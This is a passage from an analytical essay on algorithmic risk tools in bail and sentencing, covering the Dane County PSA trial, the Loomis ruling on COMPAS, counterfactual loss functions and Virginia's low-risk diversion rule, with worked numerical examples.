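No court in the trial let the PSA decide by itself, but one can work out much of what would have happened if it had. In the half of the trial without the PSA, judges gave signature bonds to 195 people for whom it would have recommended cash bail, and their outcomes are on record. Judges required cash bail from another 89 people for whom the PSA would have recommended a signature bond, and no one knows how they would have behaved on one. Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore calculate a range between the best and worst results these unknown outcomes allow. Data from the other half of the trial narrow the range, because judges there gave signature bonds to some people of the same kind.

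Even at the favourable end of the range, the PSA alone would have imposed unnecessary cash bail more often than judges did, and the difference was particularly large for non-white defendants. For violent crime, its total error rate was also significantly higher. It did not produce significantly fewer false negatives.

Part of the explanation is that the recommendations are harsh. The matrix recommends cash bail in about 36% of cases, while judges require it in about 25%, so the matrix will produce more unnecessary demands for bail unless it is far better at identifying who needs it. A county could make the matrix more lenient without changing the PSA scores. The comparison therefore tests where officials set the thresholds for cash bail as well as how well the PSA ranks people.

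The same method can evaluate any rule that someone can apply to the files. Ben-Michael and colleagues gave the inputs of the PSA to Llama 3, an open language model released in 2024, and asked it to choose between release and cash bail for each person. Llama 3 was also harsher than the judges. It made more false positives in every group and more errors overall. But it had no training on bail outcomes, and the researchers prompted it to require cash if the risks were "too high" without defining that threshold. This result is weak evidence about the much stronger models that now exist.

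### Why judges in another city did worse than the algorithm

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) appeared to reach the opposite conclusion in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*. They studied 37,855 cases before 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. All the judges saw an algorithm's scores and recommendation, and they overrode the recommendation in 18% of cases. They detained 12% of the people the algorithm would have released and released 54% of those it would have detained.

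When they overrode the algorithm, 90% of these judges did worse than it and the other 10% did better. On average, the decisions of the judges who did worse raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Nearly 70% of judges would have done better by choosing at random which recommendations to override.

The main difference from Dane County is that Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with an algorithm that releases the same share of defendants. If a judge releases 80% of defendants, the algorithm releases the 80% with the lowest scores. Their result therefore reflects only differences in ranking, whereas the PSA in Dane County used its own cut-offs and was harsher than the judges. Angelova and colleagues estimated the algorithm's misconduct rate with the same kind of extrapolation across judges that Arnold and colleagues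 used in New York.

Different ways of counting errors cannot explain the disagreement. When the number of releases is fixed, releasing one person who offends in place of one who does not adds one false negative and one false positive. The judge whose releases lead to more misconduct therefore also detains more people unnecessarily. If the PSA could demand cash from only 25% of people, as the Dane County judges did, it might or might not do better than they did.

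The two studies also address different practical questions. The Dane County trial compared judges who had a score with judges who did not, whereas every judge in the mid-Atlantic city had one. Both findings can be true, because a score can rank people better than most judges do and still fail to improve decisions if judges override it in the wrong cases.

The judges also worked in different conditions. In the mid-Atlantic city, they usually decided from a written report before the hearing. The hearing lasted under five minutes, the defendant appeared by video, and a prosecutor was almost never present. Dane County judges had the police account and sometimes heard from both sides, so they may have had more useful information that the score lacked. The Dane County analyses also treat the decision-makers as a single judge. If their skill varies as much as it does among the 62 judges, a few unusually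 good or bad ones could determine the result of a trial in one county.

Angelova and colleagues found some clues about what separates skilled judges from less skilled ones. Both groups used the information in the algorithm in similar ways and overrode it about equally often. But the less skilled judges were more likely to have worked in law enforcement. They also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. In a survey, they gave more weight to demographic factors such as race, while the skilled judges gave more to mental health, drug use and money.

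How a recommendation reaches the judge may matter as well. In the same city, release rates fell by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where the recommendation changed from release to detention. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright found that lenient recommendations made lenient bail decisions 30–40% more common in borderline cases. One possible reason is that judges who release someone against advice risk blame if the release goes badly, and a lenient recommendation reduces that risk. In Dane County, the share of people who had to post cash hardly changed.

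### How bad is a needless detention?

All these comparisons depend on how one weighs releasing someone who offends against detaining someone harmless. Let the loss from the first error be 1 and the loss from the second be L. If p is the probability that a defendant offends if released, detention has the lower expected loss when p > L(1 − p), or equivalently when p > L/(1 + L). A court that considers the errors equally bad detains above a risk of 50%. The threshold rises to 75% if the court considers a needless detention three times as bad as the other error, and falls to 25% if it considers it a third as bad.

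Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated the values of L for which the evidence favours the judges over the PSA alone, using cash bail in place of detention. The judges are preferable if L is at least 1.63 for missed court dates, or at least 0.35 for violent crime. The second threshold means that even someone who thinks a violent crime is nearly three times as bad as a needless demand for cash should prefer the judges. Below these thresholds the results are inconclusive, and the PSA alone was not clearly better at any value of L between 0.01 and 100.

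That calculation ignores types. Imai and colleagues use a scheme that takes them into account, with a cost c₀ for misconduct, a cost c₁ for needless harshness and a benefit of 1 for preventing misconduct or sparing a safe person. For a choice between a signature bond and cash, their scheme implies that cash is better when

(1 + c₀) · (chance of being preventable) > c₁ · (chance of being safe).

The chance that a person is dangerous does not affect the decision, because a dangerous person will offend whatever the judge does. Applied to detention with both costs set to 1, the rule detains Ames (1.2 against 0.4) and releases Bell (0.2 against 0.4), although they have the same risk. With the average shares for missed court dates, 13% preventable and 67% safe, cash bail is worthwhile only if the cost of a missed date is more than about four times that of needless harshness. In their full analysis,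 Imai and colleagues also find that a signature bond is best for the great majority of people unless misconduct is much worse than needless harshness.

Koch and Imai (2025), in *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss*, explain how such a scheme differs from a standard loss, which depends only on the decision and on what then happens. If a judge jails two people and neither commits a crime, the standard loss is the same for both, even if one of them would have committed no crime if released. A counterfactual loss also depends on what would have happened under the other decisions, so it can assign a greater loss to jailing that person.

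The difference matters most when a judge has more than two options. Suppose that, in a group of similar defendants, 60% would commit a crime if released and 35% if released under supervision, and none would in jail. A crime costs 10, supervision costs 1 and detention costs 4. The last row adds a regret of 1 for each milder option that would have prevented a crime just as well:

| Expected loss per person | Release | Supervision | Detention |
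|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 6.0 | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| With regret for needless harshness | 6.0 | 4.9 | 5.05 |

Under the standard loss, the judge should detain everyone in the group. Supervision becomes better than detention once the judge counts the 40% who would have behaved without conditions and the 65% who would have behaved under supervision.

A loss of this kind is useful only if someone can estimate it, but the records show only one outcome for each person. Koch and Imai assume that the records include every factor that influences both the decision and the outcome, and that every kind of person has some chance of each decision. Under these assumptions, they prove that data can show which of two policies has the lower expected loss if and only if the loss is additive, meaning that it is a sum of terms that each involve a single potential outcome, plus any term that the decision does not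 affect. The regret in the table is additive, but an extra penalty for releasing someone whom supervision would have stopped is not, because it depends on two potential outcomes for the same person.

With only two options, such as release and detention, every additive counterfactual loss ranks policies in the same way as some standard loss. A court choosing between the two could therefore use a standard loss with suitable weights instead. With three or more options, there may be no standard loss that gives the same ranking.

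### Whether a court may jail people for what they would do

Many people object to the whole calculation because they think it is wrong to jail anyone for predicted conduct, however good the prediction. A defendant awaiting trial is presumed innocent of the crime charged and has not committed the predicted one. On this view, the state must treat adults as able to choose to obey the law, and jailing them in advance takes away that choice. Even if a court knew that Ames was a preventable case, he would still have done nothing to deserve jail. The practice also seems arbitrary, because a neighbour with the same 60% risk who has not been arrested stays free.

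The usual reply is that pretrial detention is not punishment, so it does not require guilt. States quarantine people with dangerous infections to protect others, even though those people have done nothing wrong. Releasing every defendant would also harm people who are as innocent as the defendant. The neighbour's situation is different because he faces no charge and the court has no case to protect. The US Supreme Court accepted much of this reasoning in *United States v. Salerno* (1987), when it upheld a federal law that allows judges to detain people as a danger to the community.

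The comparison with quarantine is only partly convincing. Committing a crime is a choice, unlike being infectious, and people in quarantine do not usually live under the same conditions as convicts. The reply works better for missed court dates, because the court is enforcing defendants' legal duty to attend their own trial. For new crimes, it supports detention at most when supervision would not be enough.

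Someone who thinks detention on a forecast violates a right objects even to detaining people who would have offended. Giving needless detention a very high weight in the calculation therefore does not answer this objection. Respecting it requires removing detention from the list of options. A court could still use a model to decide whom to supervise or remind of a hearing.

Even a court that fully accepts the reply needs more than a high risk to justify detaining a particular person. The justification for detention is that it protects other people, and jailing someone like Bell would do so in only one case in ten.

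## State v. Loomis: what a risk estimate may decide at sentencing

In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), a year before the Dane County trial began, the Supreme Court of Wisconsin ruled on how judges may use a risk score at sentencing. A sentencing judge has to consider both what the offender deserves and the risk of another crime, and therefore needs a combining function f as well as an estimate of z. The court ruled out some versions of f but did not specify the function itself.

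### The sentence and the appeal

Prosecutors in La Crosse County said Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting, and charged him with five offences. Loomis said he had only driven the car afterwards. He pleaded guilty to the two lesser charges of trying to flee the police and driving a vehicle without the owner's permission. Prosecutors dropped the other three but had them "read in", so the judge could still take them into account.

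The judge received a presentence report with a COMPAS assessment attached. The assessment rated Loomis high risk on all three scales, for misconduct before trial, reoffending in general and violent reoffending. The report included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine the severity of a sentence or whether someone went to prison. The prosecutor cited them anyway as factors in sentencing. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record, his history under supervision and the risk scores. He sentenced Loomis to six years of confinement and five of supervision, out of a possible seventeen and a half years.

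Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. A defence expert testified that judges do not know how COMPAS compares a defendant with its reference population, or even which state those people come from. The judge refused the request, saying the sentence would have been the same without the scores.

On appeal, Loomis argued that considering the scores at all violated due process, the constitutional right to fair legal procedure. One of his objections was that defendants have a right to be sentenced on accurate information, but Northpointe would not disclose how it weighed the inputs. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin answered that Loomis could check the inputs. The report listed 21 questions and answers, including twelve earlier arrests and at least five returns to custody while on parole. This is a good answer to errors in the record, but it does not help a defendant who suspects that the formula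 gives twelve arrests too much weight.

Loomis also argued that using COMPAS violated his right to an individualised sentence, because the tool reports how people with similar histories have behaved. The court agreed that a sentence determined by the score would raise a due process problem. But it thought that a judge who considers the score alongside other facts knows more about the individual, and it expected judges to disregard scores that conflict with the rest of the case.

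His last objection was to COMPAS's use of sex. The formula was secret, so the two sides could not agree on whether COMPAS treats being male as a risk factor or only compares each person with others of the same sex. The court held that taking sex into account makes the scores more accurate, and that Loomis had not shown that the judge relied on his sex in sentencing him. He had not claimed a violation of equal protection, a separate constitutional guarantee, so the court did not rule on that.

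### What the court allowed and forbade

The court upheld the sentence and set rules for later cases. A judge may treat a COMPAS score as one relevant factor in:

- diverting a low-risk offender from prison to an alternative;
- assessing whether an offender can live safely under supervision in the community;
- setting the conditions of probation or supervision, such as drug tests or electronic monitoring.

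A judge may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be. The score also may not be the determinative factor in deciding whether someone can be supervised safely in the community. The judge must explain which other factors independently support the sentence.

Any presentence report that includes a COMPAS score must list these limits and give five warnings:

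- The company has kept the weights secret.
- The scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals.
- Some studies suggest that the tool classifies too many minority offenders as high-risk.
- It compares people with a national sample, and nobody had yet checked it on Wisconsin's population.
- Its developers designed it for corrections staff and not for sentencing.

Two justices agreed with the result but wrote separately. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack stressed that judges may consider COMPAS but may not rely on it. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wanted judges to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record. She added that the court had not understood how COMPAS works and had turned down Northpointe's request to file a brief about it.

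### The ruling as a limit on f

The uses the court allowed overlap with those it forbade. Suppose two people with the same record commit the same burglary, and the judge sends the one with the low risk score to a treatment programme and the other to prison. The ruling permits diverting a low-risk offender in this way. But the score is also the only reason one burglar is in prison and the other is not, and the ruling forbids using a score to decide who is imprisoned.

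The word "determinative" causes a similar difficulty. If a score never changes a decision, worthiness is in practice w = v and estimating z is wasted effort, but a score that does change a decision determines the outcome in that case. The judge in *Loomis* said the score had changed nothing, so the case gives little guidance on how much a score may change.

The requirement of independent support can resolve this difficulty. Let S(v) be the set of sentences that a judge could justify from the other factors alone. The judge may use z to choose within S(v), but not to go outside it. Prison for the high-risk burglar is lawful if the burglary and the record would have justified prison without the score. The court also ruled that a judge may not use the score to set the length or severity of a sentence, even within S(v). It called risk assessment a "poor fit" for that purpose and quoted the scholars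 John Monahan and Jennifer Skeem, who argue that risk should not lead to more time than a person morally deserves.

### Weights, thresholds and limits

Bothmann and colleagues do not prescribe a form for f, and there are at least three candidates. To compare them, take a burglar whose true risk of reoffending is 0.25. Each formula below gives the sentence directly, so it includes the treatment function s.

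With weights, the court adds an amount for the offence to an amount for the risk, for example 12 months plus 48 · z months. With a threshold, only the side of the cut-off matters, for example 12 months if z is below 0.4 and 48 months otherwise. In the third form, desert sets a lower limit L(v) and an upper limit U(v), and risk moves the sentence between them:

t = L(v) + z · [U(v) − L(v)].

This last form expresses limiting retributivism, a theory the legal scholar Norval Morris proposed in 1974. Morris thought that what an offender deserves sets a range of "not undeserved" punishments but does not determine a single one. He argued that other aims, including public safety, should determine the punishment within that range, and that it should be no more severe than those aims require (the parsimony principle). According to *Assessing Risk*, risk assessment in sentencing has generally followed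 this theory.

Slobogin (2021), in *Preventive Justice*, suggests a range of one to three years for burglary. These are the sentences in months under each rule if a model estimates the risk correctly, at 0.50 or at 0.75:

| Rule | Correct estimate (0.25) | Estimate of 0.50 | Estimate of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 24 | 36 | 48 |
| Threshold at 0.4 | 12 | 48 | 48 |
| Desert limits, sliding with risk | 18 | 24 | 30 |
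| Desert limits, threshold at 0.4 | 12 | 36 | 36 |

With weights, every error in the risk estimate changes the sentence in proportion to the error's size. Each 0.01 of overestimation adds about half a month, and a large enough error makes the sentence longer than any the burglary deserves. With a threshold, many errors have no effect. An estimate of 0.39 for this burglar would not change the sentence, but for someone whose true risk is 0.39, an estimate of 0.41 adds three years.

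Limits cap the harm that errors in the estimate can do. No estimate, however wrong, can keep the burglar in prison for more than 36 months. Within the range, an error can still change the sentence, and the rule for setting the sentence determines by how much. If that rule uses a threshold, a tiny error can add two years.

None of these rules protects against errors in v. In *Loomis*, the most disputed fact was whether the defendant took part in the shooting. He denied it, and no jury had considered it, but the judge found the prosecution's account more convincing and treated his involvement as a serious aggravating factor. A mistake of that kind moves the whole range. If a court wrongly treats a burglary as an armed robbery, Slobogin's limits rise from 12–36 months to 36–120 months, and even a perfect estimate of risk cannot bring the sentence back to what the person deserves.

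### How wide the limits should be

The cap is useful only if the range is fairly narrow. If a model estimates a risk of 0.75 when the true risk is 0.25, the sliding rule adds 12 months to a burglar's sentence but 42 months to an armed robber's.

The retributivists Andrew von Hirsch and Andrew Ashworth would allow variations of only 5–10%, and none for prevention, so a risk score would not affect the length of a sentence. Minnesota's guidelines fall in between, with ranges about 20 months wide for less serious felonies and about 120 months wide for the most serious. Morris accepted very wide ranges, and Slobogin agrees because people cannot say precisely what a crime deserves. In a study by Slobogin and Lauren Brinkley-Rubinstein, people's proposed punishments for stealing a pie ranged from nothing to four years, even without the most extreme answers.

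Some of the respondents may have been wrong, so this kind of disagreement does not prove that desert is vague. But a legislature has to choose a range without knowing who was right, which is a reason to avoid false precision.

Wide ranges allow two people to serve very different terms for the same crime. Slobogin would therefore combine the range with parsimony. Everyone would leave prison at the lower limit, which is 12 months for the burglar in the example, unless a validated tool showed a high risk of violent crime, and a parole board of experts would make that decision. Before keeping someone longer, the state would have to consider supervision or treatment in the community.

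The legal scholar Christopher Lewis argues that risk-based sentencing fails even for someone who accepts limiting retributivism. One reason to take this view seriously is that youth raises risk but may lower blame. The sliding rule would put a nineteen-year-old burglar nearer the top of the range than a fifty-year-old with the same record, but a finer measure of desert, if we had one, might put the younger man nearer the bottom. Slobogin would allow lower limits for youth, which addresses part of the problem.

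### Group averages and individual sentences

The law professor Sonja Starr makes a more detailed version of Loomis's complaint about group data in *Evidence-Based Sentencing and the Scientific Rationalization of Discrimination* (2014), using height as an example. In a simulated sample of 400 people, women's average height is estimated at 64.9 inches, give or take 0.4, but only 13.5% of the women are within that margin. To be 95% confident about the next woman's height, one has to allow for a range of 59.5 to 70.3 inches. Similarly, a judge who hears that a defendant's risk is 30%, with a margin from 25% to 35%, knows a group's average fairly precisely but still cannot tell whether this defendant will reoffend.

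This warning is sound as advice on how to present scores, but as an objection to using them it applies equally to a judge's own forecast, which also draws on experience of other people. Bracanović (2025), in *Sentencing algorithms and equal consideration of interests*, illustrates the critics' view with an example in which the military estimates a would-be pilot's weight from his height and muscle mass instead of weighing him. The procedure seems absurd because the military could weigh him. No instrument can measure a future crime, so a court that wants to consider risk has to generalise from other people.

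Starr's objection to particular variables is stronger. Many tools count sex, unemployment, education or family background, none of which is criminal conduct. On an instrument used in Missouri, an unemployed twenty-year-old who left high school early could not score better than average risk, even with no criminal record. The US Supreme Court has held that accurate group statistics do not by themselves justify treating men and women differently. In *Craig v. Boren* (1976), for example, it struck down an Oklahoma law that set a higher age for men than for women to buy weak beer. Loomis did not make this equal protection argument.

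If women reoffend less often than men with the same record, a tool that ignores sex will overstate women's risk. A court has to choose between accepting that inaccuracy and explicitly penalizing men for being male.

Jorgensen (2021) argues in *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law* that the right to individual treatment permits statistical prediction but requires that the burdens of law enforcement be distributed fairly. On this view, a predictor is acceptable only if people can know that it will count against them and can avoid it by their own choices. Loomis's parole violations meet the second condition, but his sex does not. The tool's secret weights make the first condition hard to meet for any predictor.

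### Whether a score changes the aims of sentencing

A tool that supplies z might also change how much weight judges give it. In *Mechanical Jurisprudence and Domain Distortion*, Pruss argues that risk tools alter how people reason about punishment. If education and family ties can lengthen a sentence, the purpose of the sentence is presumably to control crime, because those facts have no bearing on what the offender did. The court then adopts that purpose without anyone having openly chosen it. Pruss concedes that judges considered risk before they had algorithms, and that the size of the change is an empirical question.

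Starr had already run a small experiment on that question with 83 law students, who recommended sentences for two men convicted of stealing $100,000 worth of jewellery. Robert, a married executive, carried out an elaborate fraud against his employer. William, an unemployed man of twenty-one with a drinking problem, grabbed the jewels from an open display case. The facts made Robert seem more blameworthy and William more likely to reoffend. All the students read the same facts, but only some also saw a risk score for each man.

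| Who received the longer sentence | Students without scores | Students with scores |
|---|---|---|
| Robert (low risk) | 17 | 8 |
| Neither | 13 | 9 |
| William (moderate to high risk) | 13 | 23 |

The scores lengthened William's sentence by about 20 months relative to Robert's, and the average sentence was about five years. The students already had the facts behind the scores, so the most likely explanation is that seeing a score made some of them care more about risk. The experiment was small, and experienced judges may be less easily swayed than students. The students could also choose any sentence from zero to twenty years, and a narrower range based on desert would have left the scores less room to affect the result.

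### The reply that judges predict anyway

Defenders of risk tools answer that judges will predict reoffending with or without a score, and will do it worse without one. Slobogin adds that judges without scores tend to imprison people as a precaution, especially where they face election. An audit of prisoners in three states estimated that about half would go free if danger to the community were the only reason to hold them. A low score could give a judge grounds to release such people.

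When Starr reviewed the evidence, few studies had compared formulas with human forecasts of reoffending, and their results were mixed. The later bail research from New York and the mid-Atlantic city supports the defenders, because algorithms there ranked defendants better than most judges did. But the Dane County trial found no clear improvement in decisions when judges saw a score. All three studies concern bail, where the judge has less to balance against risk than at sentencing.

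Even if the defenders are right about prediction, a more accurate z can produce a worse sentence if it also changes f. Suppose the sentence in months is (1 − a) · 24 + a · 96 · z, where a is the weight given to risk, and the law intends a to be 0.1. For someone with a true risk of 0.75, the intended sentence is 28.8 months. A judge who guesses a risk of 0.50 but keeps to the intended weight imposes 26.4 months, which is 2.4 too few. A judge who has a perfect score but raises the weight to 0.5 imposes 48 months, which is 19.2 too many.

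The *Loomis* rules do little to prevent this. Judges may not let a score determine the sentence, but each judge still decides how much it should count, and an appeal court cannot easily detect a judge who gives it too much weight and cites other factors as well. Slobogin would instead make the tool's result binding in most cases. That would make f visible and the same for everyone, but a wrong estimate would then keep someone in prison with little chance of correction. A firm upper limit based on desert would protect defendants under either system without relying on judges to heed a list of warnings.

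### The law in December 2026

*Loomis* binds only Wisconsin courts, and other states have their own rules. In 2010, Indiana's supreme court ruled that scores may help decide how a person serves a sentence, but not its overall length. By 2016, Kentucky required judges to consider a defendant's risk assessment, and Washington required them to do so whenever a report was available. Slobogin reported in 2021 that about half the states used such tools in sentencing or in allocating correctional resources, and that none required judges to follow them.

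In 2025, Virginia added a general rule that a judicial officer or other responsible person must make every decision about pretrial release, sentencing, probation and parole (Code of Virginia, 2025). The rule covers any algorithm that generates recommendations or predictions, including simple decision-support systems. Defendants may challenge an algorithm's output in any way the law already permits. In WVTF's *State legislators wrestled with AI this session* (2025), the bill's sponsor, Cliff Hayes, said the bill was meant to prevent over-reliance on such tools and keep human judgement central.

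The Virginia rule specifies who decides the sentence, but not how they must decide it. A judge could comply with the rule by following the recommendation in every case, whatever f the recommendation contained. *Loomis* is stricter because it requires judges to give reasons that would support the sentence without the score.

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that rely solely on profiling or personality traits to assess the risk that a person will commit a crime. The ban does not cover tools that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts. In the terms used here, a z derived only from a person's profile may not serve as w. It is less clear how much else a tool must take into account, and a developer may try to escape the ban by adding a few facts about past offences.

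The Act classifies tools as high-risk if law-enforcement authorities use them to predict reoffending from more than a profile, or if they help judges interpret facts and apply the law. High-risk systems will have to meet requirements on data quality, documentation, accuracy and human oversight. The EU has postponed these requirements until 2 December 2027, so for now the ban applies without them.

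## Virginia's diversion of low-risk offenders: offence and risk in one rule

Wisconsin's supreme court left each judge to decide how much a risk score should count. Virginia had already decided this for some offenders in 2002, when the worksheets judges receive before sentencing began to include a rule based on both offence and risk. The rule grew out of a need for prison beds after the state abolished parole and lengthened sentences for violent crime in 1994. To make room, the legislature asked a new sentencing commission whether a statistical tool could identify the lowest-risk 25% of drug and property offenders bound for jail or prison, so that courts could punish them in some other way.

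The commission began a pilot in 1997, which the National Center for State Courts (2002) evaluated. The commission then revised the tool and introduced it statewide in July 2002.

### The rule, step by step

*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) describes the version that courts used until 2013. A probation officer or prosecutor fills in the worksheets after conviction.

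1. The offence and the criminal record determine a recommended range. If its midpoint is above 12 months the recommendation is prison, and otherwise it is local jail or no confinement.
2. The officer checks whether the person is eligible. The conviction must be for a drug offence, larceny or fraud, and the recommendation must be jail or prison. People with a current or past violent conviction are excluded, as are those who sold large quantities of cocaine or face a mandatory term.
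3. The officer adds up the points for risk.
4. If the total is below a cutoff, the officer ticks a box on the cover sheet labelled "Recommended for Alternative Punishment". For someone facing prison, the alternative is probation or a shorter term in jail. For someone facing jail, it is probation or another penalty without confinement.

Let g(v) be the sentence recommended for the offence and record, r the risk score and c the cutoff. The rule is then:

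f(v, r) = an alternative punishment if v is eligible and r < c, and g(v) otherwise.

The offence determines whether risk may count, and a high score never lengthens the recommended sentence. The rule therefore resembles limiting retributivism, but g(v) did not come from a theory of desert. According to the Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission's *2025 Annual Report* (2025), the recommendations for nonviolent offenders reflect the time such offenders served before the state abolished parole.

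To set the points, the commission studied 1,500 nonviolent offenders and looked for facts that predicted a new felony conviction within three years of returning to the community. It chose these factors:

- the type of offence, and whether there were additional offences;
- sex, age, employment and marital status;
- recent arrests or confinement;
- earlier felony convictions and adult incarcerations.

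Age has a large weight. Being under 30 adds 13 points, while five or more earlier incarcerations add only nine.

The choice between convictions and charges as the label matters here too. Within three years of sentencing, 16% of eligible people sentenced in fiscal year 2001 had a new felony conviction, and 40% had a new felony charge. A tool trained to predict charges would have had far more events in its training data, including many that ended in a dismissal or a lesser conviction.

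The commission set the cutoff so that about a quarter of offenders would fall below it, and raised it by three points in 2004. Nobody had to decide what probability of a new felony is low enough to keep someone out of prison. The judge sees only the box and, a few pages later, the number of points, not a probability.

### Two men who differ only in age

Suppose two men each sell a small amount of cocaine. Their records are the same, both are unmarried and out of work, and the guidelines recommend 14 months in prison for each. Before counting any points for age, each man scores six points below the cutoff.

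One of them is 55 and gets no points for age. He stays six points below the cutoff, so the officer ticks the box, and the judge can put him on probation and still comply with the guidelines. The other is 22 and gets 13 points for age. That puts him seven points above the cutoff, so his recommended sentence remains 14 months in prison.

The older man could have a longer record and still score lower. If he had also been in prison five times, that would add nine points to his score, leaving him four points below the younger man if their other answers matched.

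### How often judges followed the recommendation

Stevenson and Doleac, two economists, matched the commission's records of felony sentences to court files that gave each person's race and sex. To test whether the recommendation affected sentences, they compared people just above the cutoff with people just below it. The two groups are much alike, except that only those below the cutoff get the recommendation. Age, race, record and recommended sentence did not change suddenly at the cutoff, which suggests that officials were not adjusting scores to get the result they wanted.

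People just above the cutoff were 6 percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% longer. Stevenson and Doleac's *Online Appendix* (2023) reports the difference in sentence length as about 1.75 months, compared with an average sentence of just under 11 months.

Judges diverted only 44% of the people recommended for an alternative, and 16% of those who were not. In 2018, Associated Press' *Reports* described University of Virginia law school research that found courts had not diverted thousands of low-risk people.

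A judge can ignore the recommendation without consequence. Judges must give a written reason for sentencing outside the guidelines, but when the box is ticked, both the alternative and the original prison range count as inside them. The section of the state code reproduced in FindLaw's *Use of discretionary sentencing guidelines* also bars defendants from appealing on the ground that the judge failed to follow the guidelines procedure.

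Some judges also distrust the tool or have no alternative program to send people to. In a survey that Stevenson and Doleac cite, only half of Virginia's judges said they always or almost always considered the score, and one said, "I also don't go to psychics". Other research found more diversion in counties that offered an alternative such as mental health treatment.

### Incarceration, reoffending and race

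To measure the overall effect, Stevenson and Doleac compared the change in outcomes for eligible offenders after July 2002 with the change for people the tool did not cover. The state had hoped to reduce incarceration, but the share of eligible offenders who went to jail or prison stayed the same, and average sentences did not clearly change.

Judges used the score both to lower and to raise sentences, although the rule was written only to reduce them. Sentences fell by about 7% for the fifth of offenders with the lowest predicted risk and rose by about 10% for the fifth with the highest. Judges seem to have treated an empty box as a reason for severity, though it was meant only to leave the usual recommendation in place.

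In the main estimate, new felony convictions within three years rose by about one percentage point, although moving prison terms from low-risk to high-risk people should at least reduce crime. Most estimates that use other periods or count felony charges show no clear change. Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude in the final version of *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* that the tool did not detectably improve public safety or reduce incarceration.

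Part of the explanation is that the tool predicts weakly. Given a random person who reoffended and a random person who did not, it ranks the reoffender as riskier 57.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Stevenson and Doleac built a random forest with many more facts about each person, and it reached only 59.1%. They think the figures are low partly because the eligible offenders are so similar to one another. Still, among people who stayed out of jail and prison, the reconviction rate was about 14 percentage points higher in the tenth with the highest risk scores than in the tenth with the lowest.

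The score does not use race, but white defendants were 11 percentage points more likely to be rated low-risk than Black defendants with the same recommended sentence. Earlier incarceration and employment contributed most to the gap in scores, followed by sex and marital status. There is no evidence that racial disparities in sentencing grew statewide, although the data cannot rule out a 12% relative increase in Black defendants' sentences. Judges sentenced Black defendants more harshly before they had the tool, so its unequal scores did not necessarily increase the disparity.

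But among the half of judges whose sentences changed most at the cutoff, Black defendants' sentences rose by about 17% relative to those of white defendants. Stevenson and Doleac treat this as a warning rather than a general finding, because judges who respond strongly to the tool may differ from their colleagues in other ways.

### If every judge had complied

Stevenson and Doleac also simulated sentencing in Virginia if judges always followed the recommendations. Compliance can be defined in different ways, because the alternative to prison can be either probation or a shorter jail term. The online appendix reports four versions. The last column shows the change in the share of eligible people who go to jail or prison, compared with sentencing before the tool was introduced.

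| Sentence below the cutoff | Sentence above the cutoff | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| No confinement | As the judge decided | −19 |
| 12 months in jail instead of prison, no confinement instead of jail | As the judge decided | −7 |
| 12 months in jail instead of prison, no confinement instead of jail | Average for the same score and recommendation | +5 |
| No confinement | Average for the same score and recommendation | −7 |

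The averaging probably caused the increase in the third row. An average of prison terms and zeros is above zero, so everyone above the cutoff is confined for some time, including people whom judges did not confine. Sentences were shorter on average in all four versions. This supports the final article's claim that strict compliance would have reduced incarceration, but the size of the reduction depends heavily on what the state would count as an alternative.

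The consequences for young people were more consistent. In the main simulation, the chance of incarceration for defendants under 23 rose by about 15 percentage points relative to older defendants, and their sentences became about 45% longer. Black defendants' chance of incarceration rose by 3.7 points relative to white defendants', but that effect was smaller and no longer statistically significant when the simulation gave low-risk people facing prison short jail terms instead of releasing them.

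### Youth raises risk and lowers blame

Young people are more likely to commit new crimes, so youth raises z. But many people think a twenty-year-old is less to blame than a forty-year-old for the same act, because young people's brains are still developing and they are more impulsive and more easily led by friends. On that view, youth lowers the desert part of worthiness.

American law gives weight to the second idea. Every state has a separate justice system for children, usually those under 18, and some states extend lenient treatment to people in their early twenties. In Virginia, a judge can commit a first offender who was under 21 at the time of the crime to the corrections department for at most four years, unless the crime was murder or one of the most serious sexual offences. But the diversion rule uses age only in the risk score, where youth counts against the defendant.

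Whether youth should lengthen or shorten a sentence then depends on the weight of risk. Suppose that the 55-year-old deserves 14 months for selling the cocaine and the 22-year-old deserves 11, and that their chances of a new felony conviction are 10% and 25%. A court adds m · z months for risk, so their sentences are

14 + 0.10m and 11 + 0.25m.

These are equal when m is 20. A court that sets m at 10 gives the older man 15 months and the younger man 13.5. A court that sets m at 40 gives them 18 and 21 months respectively. The courts agree about the men's blame and risk but disagree about which man should serve longer.

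Virginia's judges were lenient to young defendants. The risk score gives everyone under 30 the same 13 points, but Stevenson and Doleac counted only defendants under 23 as young, because the tradition of leniency does not extend to people in their late twenties. Judges diverted defendants under 23 about 6 or 7 percentage points more often than older defendants with the same score and the same recommended sentence, whether or not the box was ticked. In the appendix, young defendants' sentences are about 23% shorter than those of comparable older defendants.

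After 2002, the tool raised the chance of incarceration for eligible defendants under 23 by 4 percentage points, and the length of their sentences by about 12%, relative to older eligible defendants. That is only about a quarter of the increase that full compliance would have brought.

### Whether judges erred or applied a different rule

The judges may have underestimated how often young people reoffend. Research on bail gives this some support, since most judges in the mid-Atlantic city made worse decisions than the algorithm when they overrode it. Stevenson and Doleac instead favour the explanation that judges knew the young were riskier but applied a different f, in which youth also reduces blame.

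Sentences alone cannot show which is right. Two judges might both add 20 months times the risk, and both give the two cocaine sellers 16 months. The first judge thinks each man deserves 14 months and wrongly believes each has a 10% risk. The second thinks the younger man deserves only 11 months and knows his risk is 25%. Their decisions are identical, but only the first judge has made a mistake about z.

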